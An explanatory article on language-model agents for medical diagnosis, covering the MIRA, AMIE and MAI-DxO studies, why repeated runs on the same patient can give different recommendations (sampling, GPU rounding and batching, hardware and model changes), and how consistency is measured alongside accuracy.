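# Language model agents for medical diagnosis: inconsistent recommendations and misaligned treatment plans

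## What is a diagnostic agent, and how well does one perform today?

A diagnostic agent is a language model that uses tools to gather information about a patient over several steps, then proposes a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to the text it is given. When used as a chatbot, it answers from whatever the user types in, but as an agent it can also make tool calls, which are requests to other systems, such as a search of the patient's record or an order for a blood test. The results come back as text, and the model uses them to choose its next request. A run is one complete pass through a case, from the first input to the final recommendation.

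Developers hope that diagnostic agents will relieve doctors of routine work, since doctors spend a good part of each shift using the hospital's record system. Two problems make these agents hard to rely on. An agent can give the same patient different recommendations on different runs. It can also consistently recommend something that doesn't suit the patient, because the diagnosis is wrong or the plan is a poor fit for the patient's health and wishes.

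### One patient, step by step

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Jakob Kather and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent that handles emergency-department cases inside a sealed copy of a hospital record system. In the paper's worked example, the patient has a cough, fever and shortness of breath.

MIRA starts with little more than the main complaint and has to ask for the rest. Its instructions call for one or two questions at a time, beginning with open questions and moving to narrower ones about past illness, medicines, allergies and habits. In the tests, a second language model plays the patient and answers from the history that the real patient's doctors recorded. A different agent might start from a recording of a consultation with a human doctor, but it then couldn't ask the patient anything the doctor forgot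 to ask.

After the interview, MIRA calls a planning tool, which prompts the model to list what is still unclear and plan conditional next steps, such as using CT if ultrasound is unavailable. It then retrieves the physical examination findings (weak breath sounds on both sides) and orders a long list of blood tests. The white cell count is 13.6, above the upper limit of 10, which suggests infection. Three results, including D-dimer (a test that helps rule out blood clots), come back as "N/A" because the doctors who treated the real patient never ordered those tests.

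By now the agent should have a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. Pneumonia is the obvious candidate, but a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) also causes breathlessness, and some patients with one have a cough and fever. The list determines which test is worth ordering next. MIRA requests a CT scan of the chest and asks the radiologist to look for pneumonia. The report describes dense consolidation in the upper left lung, meaning fluid or inflammatory material has filled the air spaces. MIRA diagnoses pneumonia, admits the patient, and prescribes the patient's usual medicines plus two antibiotics, with doses.

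MIRA has no tool for looking up textbooks or guidelines, so any medical guidance it applies comes from the model's training. Google's agent AMIE, by contrast, has a second model that works in the background and checks the case against written guidelines.

Choosing "pneumonia" is diagnosis, and everything after it is treatment planning, which draws on different facts. The same blood panel showed creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at 1.4 against an upper limit of 1.2. This result doesn't help distinguish pneumonia from a clot, but it can change the dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys. Whether the patient lives alone or refuses to stay in hospital doesn't affect the diagnosis either, but it may determine the treatment plan.

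MIRA's results show that a diagnostic score is a poor guide to the quality of the treatment plan, for both the agent and the doctors it was compared with. In 38 appendicitis cases, both MIRA and the doctor who worked on the same case made the correct diagnosis, but MIRA's antibiotic orders met the guideline in 21 of them and the doctors' orders in 5.

### What the sources add, and where they fail

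Textbooks and guidelines supply general knowledge, such as which causes are common and which treatments work. They go out of date, and they cannot contain local facts. Under the gallbladder infection guideline that Kather and colleagues used for grading, doctors should consider local antibiotic resistance and drug availability, but the guideline does not include that information. The patients' records run from 2008 to 2019, so the team graded against newer guidance instead of treating the original antibiotic prescriptions as the right answer.

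A professional database, such as a drug formulary or a catalogue of procedures, adds exact names, doses and codes. MIRA's procedure catalogue has 85,257 entries, and a search returns at most ten. If the procedure it wants isn't among them, the agent is instructed to search again or skip it. A badly worded search can therefore leave a necessary operation out of the plan, with nothing there to indicate the omission.

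Lab results give information about the individual patient that a textbook can't. But they can be missing, as the D-dimer was, or inaccurate because the sample was damaged, and each describes only one moment. MIRA receives only the earliest value of each test, to keep the case as it looked on arrival, so its data don't show whether a value is rising or falling.

The medical history adds earlier diagnoses, operations and current drugs. Readers often can't tell from the record what is missing. Kather and colleagues had to drop some pneumonia cases because the chest X-ray had been taken at another hospital and never entered the records they were using, although the treating doctors probably had it. Drug lists are especially weak. Some in this dataset give a dose and frequency for every drug, while others give only names. The team cites a study of hospital admissions in which 53.6% of patients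 had at least one unintended discrepancy in their medication list and compiling a proper list took a median of 24 minutes.

A recording or transcript of the consultation holds the patient's own words, including details the doctor thought too minor to write down, but it misses whatever the patient had no chance to say. In its published replies to the referees of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the MIRA team cites research on emergency departments in which patients spoke for about 12 seconds before being interrupted, and only about 20% finished their opening statement. Speech recognition can also get a drug name wrong or drop a "not". A transcript also leaves out the patient's colour, posture and effort in breathing unless somebody mentions them.

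In practice these sources contradict one another, and part of a doctor's skill is knowing which to doubt. MIRA's test removes some of that work. When a real record contained a warning that the medication list might be inaccurate, the developers instructed the simulated patient to ignore the warning and treat the list as true. MIRA could therefore get a complete and correct list just by asking good questions.

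### MIRA against ten doctors

The test set contains 574 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of records from one academic hospital in Boston. Each case has one of eight target conditions: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pancreatic cancer, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism or urinary tract infection. The model had eleven tools. It did not see the list of conditions and had to name the diagnosis in its own words.

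Press accounts have mixed up several figures from this study. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* separates them best. MIRA named the right condition in 88.9% of all 574 cases. On the 311 cases that doctors also worked through, MIRA scored 87.8% and the doctors scored 78.1%. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), attributes the 78.1% to a panel of six physicians, but the study's supplement shows that four board-certified physicians achieved that score. The six were an earlier group, mostly doctors still in training, who scored about 71.7% based on the supplement's counts.

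A language model compared each answer with the recorded diagnosis and marked it right if the broad condition matched. Its instructions accept "appendicitis without local peritonitis" for a patient with "acute appendicitis with appendicolith", and "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" for a patient with cholecystitis. A physician who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with 96.5% of them, so the model applied the rule accurately. The same rule applied to the doctors' answers. It is a lenient rule, and an answer that passes might still leave out the complication that decides the treatment.

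The supplement also lists, for each condition, how often only one side got a case right.

| Condition | Shared cases | Only MIRA right | Only the doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 |
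| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 |

In the remaining 245 cases, MIRA and the doctors were both right (225) or both wrong (20). The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't statistically significant for any single condition after correcting for testing eight conditions. The data therefore don't support a claim that MIRA outperforms doctors on a particular condition, such as pneumonia.

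In the table, MIRA's lead is widest in percentage terms for pneumonia, a net five cases out of 26, and urinary tract infection is not far behind. These counts don't support the claim by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield that the gap was smallest for those two conditions. Xing, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), also argued that MIRA's lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Xing was right that pneumonia and urinary infection are the hard conditions. On the full set, MIRA found 72.4% of pneumonias and 77.6% of urinary infections, against 98.6% of appendicitis cases, so it did worst in the group that includes the patient with cough and fever.

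Xing's other objection, that MIRA ordered far more blood values than the doctors, is harder to dismiss. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values in the original records, while the board-certified doctors requested 28.3%. The extra information could by itself explain part of MIRA's extra accuracy. The team answers that MIRA still requested only about half of what the real hospital had measured, and that the extra tests were cheap blood values. The doctors had to select blood values one by one from a list of about 250, without the ready-made panels that hospitals use, which probably reduced how many they ordered. The doctors requested more imaging than MIRA, both scans that were not in the record and, by a slight margin, scans that were.

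### What the referees objected to

The first version of the study compared MIRA only with the six doctors, four of them residents. All three referees who wrote reports thought this too weak a basis for a claim about "human physicians". The team then recruited the four board-certified doctors, who had 7 to 11 years of experience, to work through the same 311 cases. They scored higher than the first group but lower than MIRA. The new group is still small, and each case went to only one doctor from each group, so 78.1% is the pooled score of four people on four separate sets of cases. All of them worked in the German system but were tested on American records, through an unfamiliar interface.

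A second objection, from one referee, was that every encounter fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates, while emergency departments are full of patients with several illnesses or vague symptoms. The team replied that the labels served only for sampling and grading, and that the cases kept all of the patients' other illnesses. Some patients took more than 30 drugs, and in one case MIRA noticed and treated a dangerously high potassium level in a patient with diabetes, alongside the main condition. This reply addresses multiple illnesses fairly well, but it is weaker on vague symptoms, because the team included only patients whose discharge diagnosis could be supported by the first day's evidence. It also excluded people who had entered hospital under a completely different working diagnosis. A second opinion would help those patients most, because their original doctors had at first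 got the diagnosis wrong.

The referees also disliked the "N/A" replies, but the team kept them. It argued that having another language model make up plausible results would require a model that understands how 26 drugs and several diseases interact in one body, and nobody could easily check its output. A missing result at least resembles what happens when a machine breaks or a sample spoils. This defence is reasonable, but the replies also give MIRA and the comparison doctors a faint hint about what the original doctors suspected, because a test returns a value only if those doctors thought it worth ordering.

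Every patient in the original set had been admitted to hospital, so it could not be used to test whether MIRA would send anyone home. The team therefore built 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, with four variants of each of 20 patients. MIRA admitted all 38 who needed admission, but also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Unnecessary admission is the safer error for an emergency department, though hospital beds are scarce and a stay carries its own risks.

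The team also added a safety review, in which one board-certified physician read 468 medication orders for 56 patients. The physician found a few duplicate or unclear orders, but no severe drug interactions and no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. One referee still considered the review limited for an agent meant to act on its own, and the team then extended part of the medication analysis to all 311 cases.

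Two doubts remain that no revision could remove. First, the simulated patient draws on a history that a doctor had already organized, and a referee called this patient "a perfect historian". In tests, it gave consistent answers to 99.4% of reworded questions and never revealed the diagnosis in 933 conversations. Those checks show that the simulated patient is reliable, but real patients in pain are often unreliable. Second, the underlying model's training data may have included these records. The team considers this unlikely because access to MIMIC-IV requires registration and a data agreement, but it now describes its results as a possible upper bound.

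TU Dresden, where Kather's group is based, says MIRA performed at the level of physicians and did better in some areas. That seems fair for these eight conditions in this simulation. The percentages don't show whether a second run on the same patient would reach the same answer, a property called repeatability that has to be measured separately.

### AMIE and MAI-DxO

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) appeared in the same week as MIRA, in a paper by Valentin Liévin and colleagues at Google. The trial mainly tested treatment planning. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians handled 100 multi-visit scenarios across five specialties, with actors playing the patients by text chat. The standards were British guidelines from BMJ Best Practice and NICE, which advises the National Health Service.

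AMIE matched the physicians on overall management, and its plans were more precise about treatments and tests and followed the guidelines more closely. The Decoder reports that assessors judged AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians' plan. A system that checks every case against guidelines should do well when it is judged by them, and experts disagreed about how much that matters. Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh attributed many of the reported advantages to the precision and completeness of AMIE's plans and saw no clear difference in clinical correctness. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told Science Media Centre Spain that following guidelines so closely may or may not help in real clinics, where adapting to the individual often matters as much. In an earlier study with real patients, doctors wrote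 more practical and cheaper plans than AMIE did.

Liévin and colleagues also built RxQA, a test of drug knowledge, from two national formularies. AMIE beat the physicians on the harder questions, but even on the easier ones the best score was below 75%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues, describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that considers both diagnosis and its cost. It divides the work among several model roles, including a steward that tracks spending and can veto tests of low value. Its cases come from the published case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and are much harder than ordinary emergency work. When the system asks for a test that the published case doesn't mention, a language model supplies a plausible result, an approach that MIRA's developers rejected. According to the MIRA team's summary of the preprint,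 MAI-DxO was more accurate than physicians and spent about 20% less on tests. This weakens the idea that an agent can become more accurate only by ordering more tests. However, the result doesn't show how well the system would diagnose everyday patients, and its accuracy can't be compared with MIRA's 87.8% because the two sets of cases have almost nothing in common.

### Good at the end of a case, weaker at the start

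All these scores measure the final answer. A study of 21 language models looked at the earlier steps, using staged vignettes, which are written patient cases that reveal information a piece at a time. The models produced weak differential diagnoses early on, when they had little information, but their final diagnoses were more than 90% accurate once they had the findings.

The two results are consistent. Pneumonia is not a difficult diagnosis when a CT report describes dense consolidation, but when the only findings are a cough and a fever, a model has to keep pulmonary embolism and other less likely causes on its list long enough to test for them. An agent depends on that early list more than a chatbot does, because the list guides its tool calls. If pulmonary embolism is missing from the list, the agent may never order the scan that would have shown it, and will then make its final diagnosis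 from incomplete evidence. MIRA's headline score doesn't measure how often this happens, because the graders saw only one diagnosis per case, entered at the end of the run, and the results available to the agent came from tests that real doctors had chosen.

### The models underneath are old

MIRA runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE runs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have superseded all three. Both trials appeared in June 2026, but the 87.8% result is for models from 2024.

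Google's researchers tested AMIE's specialised parts (the second agent, the guideline checks and the extra training) with both an older and a newer model. The parts made a large difference with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash they gave almost no advantage over the plain model. On RxQA, the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5, with no medical additions, scored about as well as the full AMIE system, and those models now have successors. A current model would probably do better than AMIE did in the same trial, at least on the parts that depend on medical knowledge.

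It is less clear how much of this applies to MIRA, because its developers published no results from such a swap. Much of MIRA's software connects the model to the hospital's records and ordering system, and a stronger model would still need that connection. It would also still receive "N/A" for the D-dimer and lack the X-ray from the other hospital.

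## Why can the same agent treat the same patient differently on two runs?

A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes than MIRA's did, but it could still give the same patient different plans on two runs. Some of the variation is intentional, because most systems choose words partly at random, and some comes from rounding errors in the computers that run the model. A small difference can then become a large one, because what the agent looks up changes what the model reads before its next decision.

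### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks tokens other than the most probable one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

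Suppose an agent is about to name one of two antibiotics, and drug A scores 1 point higher than drug B. At temperature $T$, the probability of A depends only on the gap between the scores and equals $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$. At a temperature of 1, the agent names A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap and changes the split to 88% and 12%.

| Temperature | Drug A | Drug B | Chance that two runs name different drugs |
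|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The top option's probability falls as more candidates are added. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which the best of four possible actions scores 1.15 points above the runner-up but has only a 64% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raises that chance but doesn't change which option scores highest. If the top option is drug A and drug A is wrong for the patient, the agent will recommend the wrong drug more consistently.

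How much sampling matters depends on the question. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent three clinical prompts to two small models, 20 times each. When the models were asked for a treatment or for the most urgent action in a deteriorating patient, sampling produced 14 to 20 different replies. When they were asked for one lab value from a note, one model gave the same reply every time and the other gave three versions.

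Differently worded answers can recommend the same treatment, so a multiple-choice test shows more clearly whether the decision itself changed. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, ran 91 questions on children's hormone disorders ten times at each of three temperatures. Their best model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, chose the same option on all ten runs for 25 questions at a temperature of 0.3 and for 14 at 1.0.

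The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed can therefore make a run repeatable, but it doesn't raise the probability the model assigns to drug A, so another seed could still lead to a recommendation for drug B.

Developers can also set the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software usually skips the draw and takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Not every model offers this option. GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

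### Rounding on shared servers

Greedy decoding often produces different text on different runs, although it should produce the same text every time. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer on all ten runs for about 67% of professional accounting questions, and the same wording for fewer than 5%. All five models are now old, but the cause of this variation is still present in current systems.

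The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps three significant digits stores 1,234 as 1,230, so adding 4 to 1,230 twice leaves the total at 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it stores as 1,240. BF16, a number format commonly used to run language models, is about this coarse, and each token takes billions of additions.

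One common explanation for why the order changes between runs, repeated in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that a graphics chip (GPU) works on many sums in parallel and the parts finish in a different order each time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers this incomplete. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

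One proposed explanation is batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one patient's recommendation can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though none of their data enters the patient's calculation.

Two other results support the batching explanation. When Atil and colleagues ran one of their models on their own GPUs, without the usual speed optimisations, its output stopped varying. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one request at a time, each of their twelve temperature-0 set-ups gave 20 identical replies out of 20. When they sent other requests alongside, the text of the replies began to vary in four of the twelve. The replies about the deteriorating patient all named the same urgent action but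 differed in diagnosis, giving different kinds of shock as the cause of the patient's condition.

A rounding error changes the output only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After further splits, there were 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

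Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are. In the three small models they tested, the median gap between the top two scores was 4 to 19 points, compared with 1 point on the same scale for the two antibiotics. Rounding can't change which score is higher when the gap is 4 points or more. But about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and moving from one type of GPU to another typically shifted the gap by 0.06.

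Rounding is more likely to change a longer reply. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, a reply of $L$ tokens will differ somewhere with probability $1-(1-p)^L$. With a flip rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token reply would differ 63% of the time. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often replies would diverge, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is close for such a simple model.

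Reasoning models are especially prone to this variation because they write out a long chain of working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one on mathematics problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Over 90% of the problems produced differing text in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a format that keeps far more digits but roughly doubles memory use and running time.

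Engineers have since found cheaper fixes:

- Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the chip routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of the sums. All 1,000 Feynman replies then came out identical. In a separate speed test, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26.
- The developers of SGLang, a widely used server program, built on this work to add a deterministic mode, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.
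- *LLM-42* (2026) presents a system that generates text at full speed, checks it against a slower repeatable calculation and backs up when the two disagree. Only requests that need repeatable output pay the cost.
- Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the sums across three types of Nvidia GPU as well as across batch sizes. In their twelve combinations of model and test, one problem in one combination still differed between GPUs, because of a single tied token, and its final answer didn't change.

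These fixes work only where the company running the server has installed them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes batching as a reason why the same prompt gives different text at temperature 0. A hospital that buys access to a model usually can't see how the provider batches requests, so it shouldn't assume that temperature 0 gives repeatable advice unless the provider guarantees it. Repeatable settings also may not make the advice safer.

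### Different hardware and software builds

A different machine or a different version of the software that drives it can also change the order of the sums. With the ordinary BF16 set-up, Cooper and colleagues found that between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test, produced different text on at least two of three GPU types. On a single GPU, changes in batching alone altered at most about 25% of replies. These figures count all differences in the text, including harmless ones.

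D'Amario and colleagues looked at the chosen answers instead. They repeated the 91 questions on a second computer with the four best of their six small medical models, using greedy decoding, the same prompt and the same version of the main model library. The first computer used version 11.8 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and the second used version 12.8.

| Model | Same answer on both computers | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
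|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-8B | 45% | +1.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 60% | +4.4 |
| Diabetica-o1 | 63% | −2.2 |
| Diabetica-7B | 75% | +1.1 |

None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B changed its answer on about 36 questions, yet its score rose by only four. With five options per question, the model can switch from one wrong answer to another without changing its score, and a newly correct answer can cancel out a newly wrong one. Many of the questions ask for the best next step in a child's care, so two clinics using the same model, with the same average score, could manage the same child differently.

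D'Amario and colleagues attribute the shift to the CUDA builds, but the two computers also had different GPUs, an L40S and an RTX 5090, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes. People without medical training also sorted most of the free-text replies into answer options, which may have added some disagreement.

The rates probably overstate the problem for a current large model. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and answered about a third of the questions correctly. A model that is unsure of an answer is likely to have more near-ties, and Atil and colleagues found that answers were generally steadier where accuracy was higher. Even so, the study shows that a routine computer upgrade can change medical answers while barely changing overall accuracy, which is the usual check.

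### How differences build up across an agent's steps

An agent's output may be a tool call whose result shapes its next decision, so a variation in that output can affect the rest of the run. A variation in a chatbot's output affects only that reply unless the user responds. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's run as two nested loops. In the inner loop, each token affects the tokens after it. In the outer loop, each action affects what the agent learns and therefore its later actions.

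For the patient with a cough, fever and shortness of breath, the agent might request a chest CT on one run to look for pneumonia. On another run, it might look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, by requesting a scan that uses injected dye timed to show those arteries. An ordinary chest CT can miss such a clot. The agent would then have different evidence on each run, and could reach a sensible conclusion from it both times.

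Searches can make two runs diverge in the same way. MIRA's catalogue search returns only a short list of procedures, so two wordings of one request can bring back different procedures. An agent that looks up "pneumonia antibiotics" may open a different guideline page, with a different dose, from one that looks up "pneumonia antibiotics in kidney disease".

Differences between runs are easy to miss in a summary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the details it fills in for each call, and hypothesizes that the sequence varies much less than the details. For example, two runs could both search a guideline, order a scan and prescribe a drug, but differ in the dose.

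Two runs that usually agree at each step can still often differ somewhere over a whole case. Suppose a run involves ten decisions, and a second run matches each of them 97% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten match is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so roughly one pair of runs in four would differ somewhere. For 95% of pairs to match throughout, each decision would have to match about 99.5% of the time.

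The 74% estimate relies on the strong assumption that mismatches are independent. They may instead cluster in difficult patients, for whom several choices are about equally good, while straightforward patients get the same treatment every time. If the same 3% of pairs accounted for all the mismatches, 97% of pairs would match throughout. If no pair ever had more than one mismatch, only 70% would. The estimate is therefore near the low end of the possible range.

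The calculation also treats early and late decisions alike, but the available evidence suggests that they differ. In an experiment on repeated orders, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated record system, at two temperatures. The runs diverged in 162 sets of five, and in 129 of those sets they diverged at the agent's first action. Larger models may behave differently.

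Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, also treat an early split as something that can grow over later turns. They trained a neural network to estimate, from the agent's current position in a task, how far future runs will diverge. Such an estimate could in principle flag a case as unstable before the agent finishes it.

An agent can take different paths on two runs and still recommend the same care. Either a chest X-ray or a CT scan may reveal pneumonia, and an agent that asks about allergies before past illnesses should still learn about both. In the experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues, one model at a near-zero temperature took differing paths in 8 of the 20 tasks where it placed orders, but the orders differed in only 3. In the tasks where the other model placed orders, its orders differed whenever its paths did. Counting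 every change of path would exaggerate the risk to patients, but comparing only the final diagnoses would miss differences in tests and drugs.

### Model updates and new facts about the patient

Two runs can also differ because the provider has replaced the model behind a service between them and kept the name. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an early case from research by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A diagnostic agent could give the same advice every time a hospital tests it on a case one month, then give different advice the next. Repeating each case many times on a single day wouldn't reveal this.

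Changing the company that hosts the model can have a similar effect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the same downloadable model has performed differently on different companies' servers, and links the gaps to how each company formats prompts, compresses the model and runs it.

Sometimes the prompt changes in a part that the user never sees. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that spanned two days, the change of date produced differences that looked like variation between GPUs. They had to fix the date before they could measure the hardware's effect.

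Unlike other causes of variation, new information about the patient should change the agent's answer. An agent is making a mistake if it repeats its earlier plan after a blood test shows a dangerously high potassium level, or after the patient mentions a penicillin allergy missing from the record. A test that reruns an agent on live records can't distinguish this kind of change from unwanted variation.

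Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the text given to the model, each tool call and each result, and replaying the recorded results when testing whether a run repeats. With those logs and the model's version number, a reviewer can find where two runs first differ. If the same model had read identical text up to that point, the likely cause is sampling or rounding. If a lab result had changed, the second plan may be the better one.

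## How is consistency measured, and how does it differ from accuracy?

To measure how often an agent changes its advice, a tester must run the same case several times and decide which answers count as the same. Most such tests are easier to run because they need no answer key, but without one, a good result doesn't show that the advice is right.

### The FDA's definitions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps diagnose patients. Its 2025 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, defines repeatability as "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions" and reproducibility as the closeness of agreement under "different, pre-specified conditions".

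A repeatability test of a diagnostic agent keeps the case, model version, prompt, settings and tool results the same, while a reproducibility test deliberately changes something, such as the wording of the prompt. D'Amario and colleagues measured repeatability with ten runs at one temperature and reproducibility by comparing two computers. Testers should name the conditions in advance, because otherwise they could try many changes and report only those that made no difference.

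The FDA's main example is a device that measures a signal from the patient's body. The FDA suggests summarising the results with a standard deviation or a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average). Both need numerical output, and a recommendation to admit a patient and start an antibiotic has no average, so researchers who test language models mostly use other measures. The FDA also notes in the draft that a study of this kind doesn't measure the reference standard (the best available evidence of whether the patient has the disease), so a device could get a perfect result by repeating the same wrong diagnosis every time.

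The guidance won't be binding even when final, and under it some devices don't need a repeatability study. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency wants to finalise the guidance in fiscal year 2027 and draft separate advice on generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA has also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026), the paper lists non-determinism among the reasons these devices may carry unusual risks.

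### Four ways to score repeated runs

Suppose an agent assesses four patients with pneumonia, five times each, and decides whether to admit them (A) or send them home (H).

| Patient | Right answer | Five runs | All five agree | Pairs of runs that disagree | Fleiss' kappa | All five right (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A A A A A | Yes | 0 of 10 | – | Yes |
| 2 | H | H H H H H | Yes | 0 of 10 | – | Yes |
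| 3 | A | A A A A H | No | 4 of 10 | – | No |
| 4 | A | H H H H H | Yes | 0 of 10 | – | No |
| All | | 14 of 20 right | 75% | 10% | 0.80 | 50% |

Exact agreement is the share of patients for whom every run gives the same answer, here 75%. It is a strict measure, since one differing run out of five counts the same as a three-to-two split. It also tends to fall as testers add runs, so a figure from five runs per patient isn't comparable with one from ten.

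Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen runs on the same patient give different answers. It doesn't systematically rise or fall with the number of runs. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between two antibiotics at a temperature of 1, it was 39%.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs that agree, which is 0.90 in the table. The agent answered A on 9 of 20 runs and H on 11, so if it had assigned those answers to patients at random, two runs would have agreed with probability $P_e = 0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.505$. Kappa is therefore 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict.

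Kappa can be very low even when runs rarely disagree. For example, an agent might check 20 patients for a blood clot, five times each, and answer "no clot" on 95 of the 100 runs, with its five "clot" answers falling on five different patients. As in the table, 90% of pairs agree, but chance alone would produce 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Kappa makes the agent look more erratic than it would seem to a doctor using it, but it does detect a real fault, because the "clot" answers aren't tied to any particular patient. Readers can see both the high agreement and this fault when a study reports percent agreement alongside kappa.

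The last measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ runs on a case succeed, and it does need an answer key. If an agent was right on $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that case is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the tester averages it over all cases. For patient 3, pass^2 is 6/10. Patient 4 shows why the answer key matters: the agent sends this patient home every time, which looks perfect on agreement and scores zero on pass^k. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It rises with every extra run, so it flatters an agent whose users will see only one answer.

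### Two agents that are both right 80% of the time

Two agents can have the same 80% accuracy but differ in consistency. A steady agent might always be right for 80% of patients and always wrong for the other 20%, while an erratic agent might be right on 80% of its runs for every patient.

Testing each patient once can't distinguish the two agents, however many patients the test includes. Either agent has an 80% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient the right answer, so in a test of 100 such patients both have the same chance of getting any given score. MIRA's 88.9% could likewise come from an agent that always fails on one patient in nine, one that occasionally fails on any patient, or something in between.

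| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| One of two runs right, the other wrong | 0% | 32% |
| All five runs right (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five runs right (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

Running each agent a second time on every patient quickly distinguishes the erratic agent from the consistent one. With only ten patients, there is a 2% chance that the erratic agent would never give one right and one wrong answer for the same patient.

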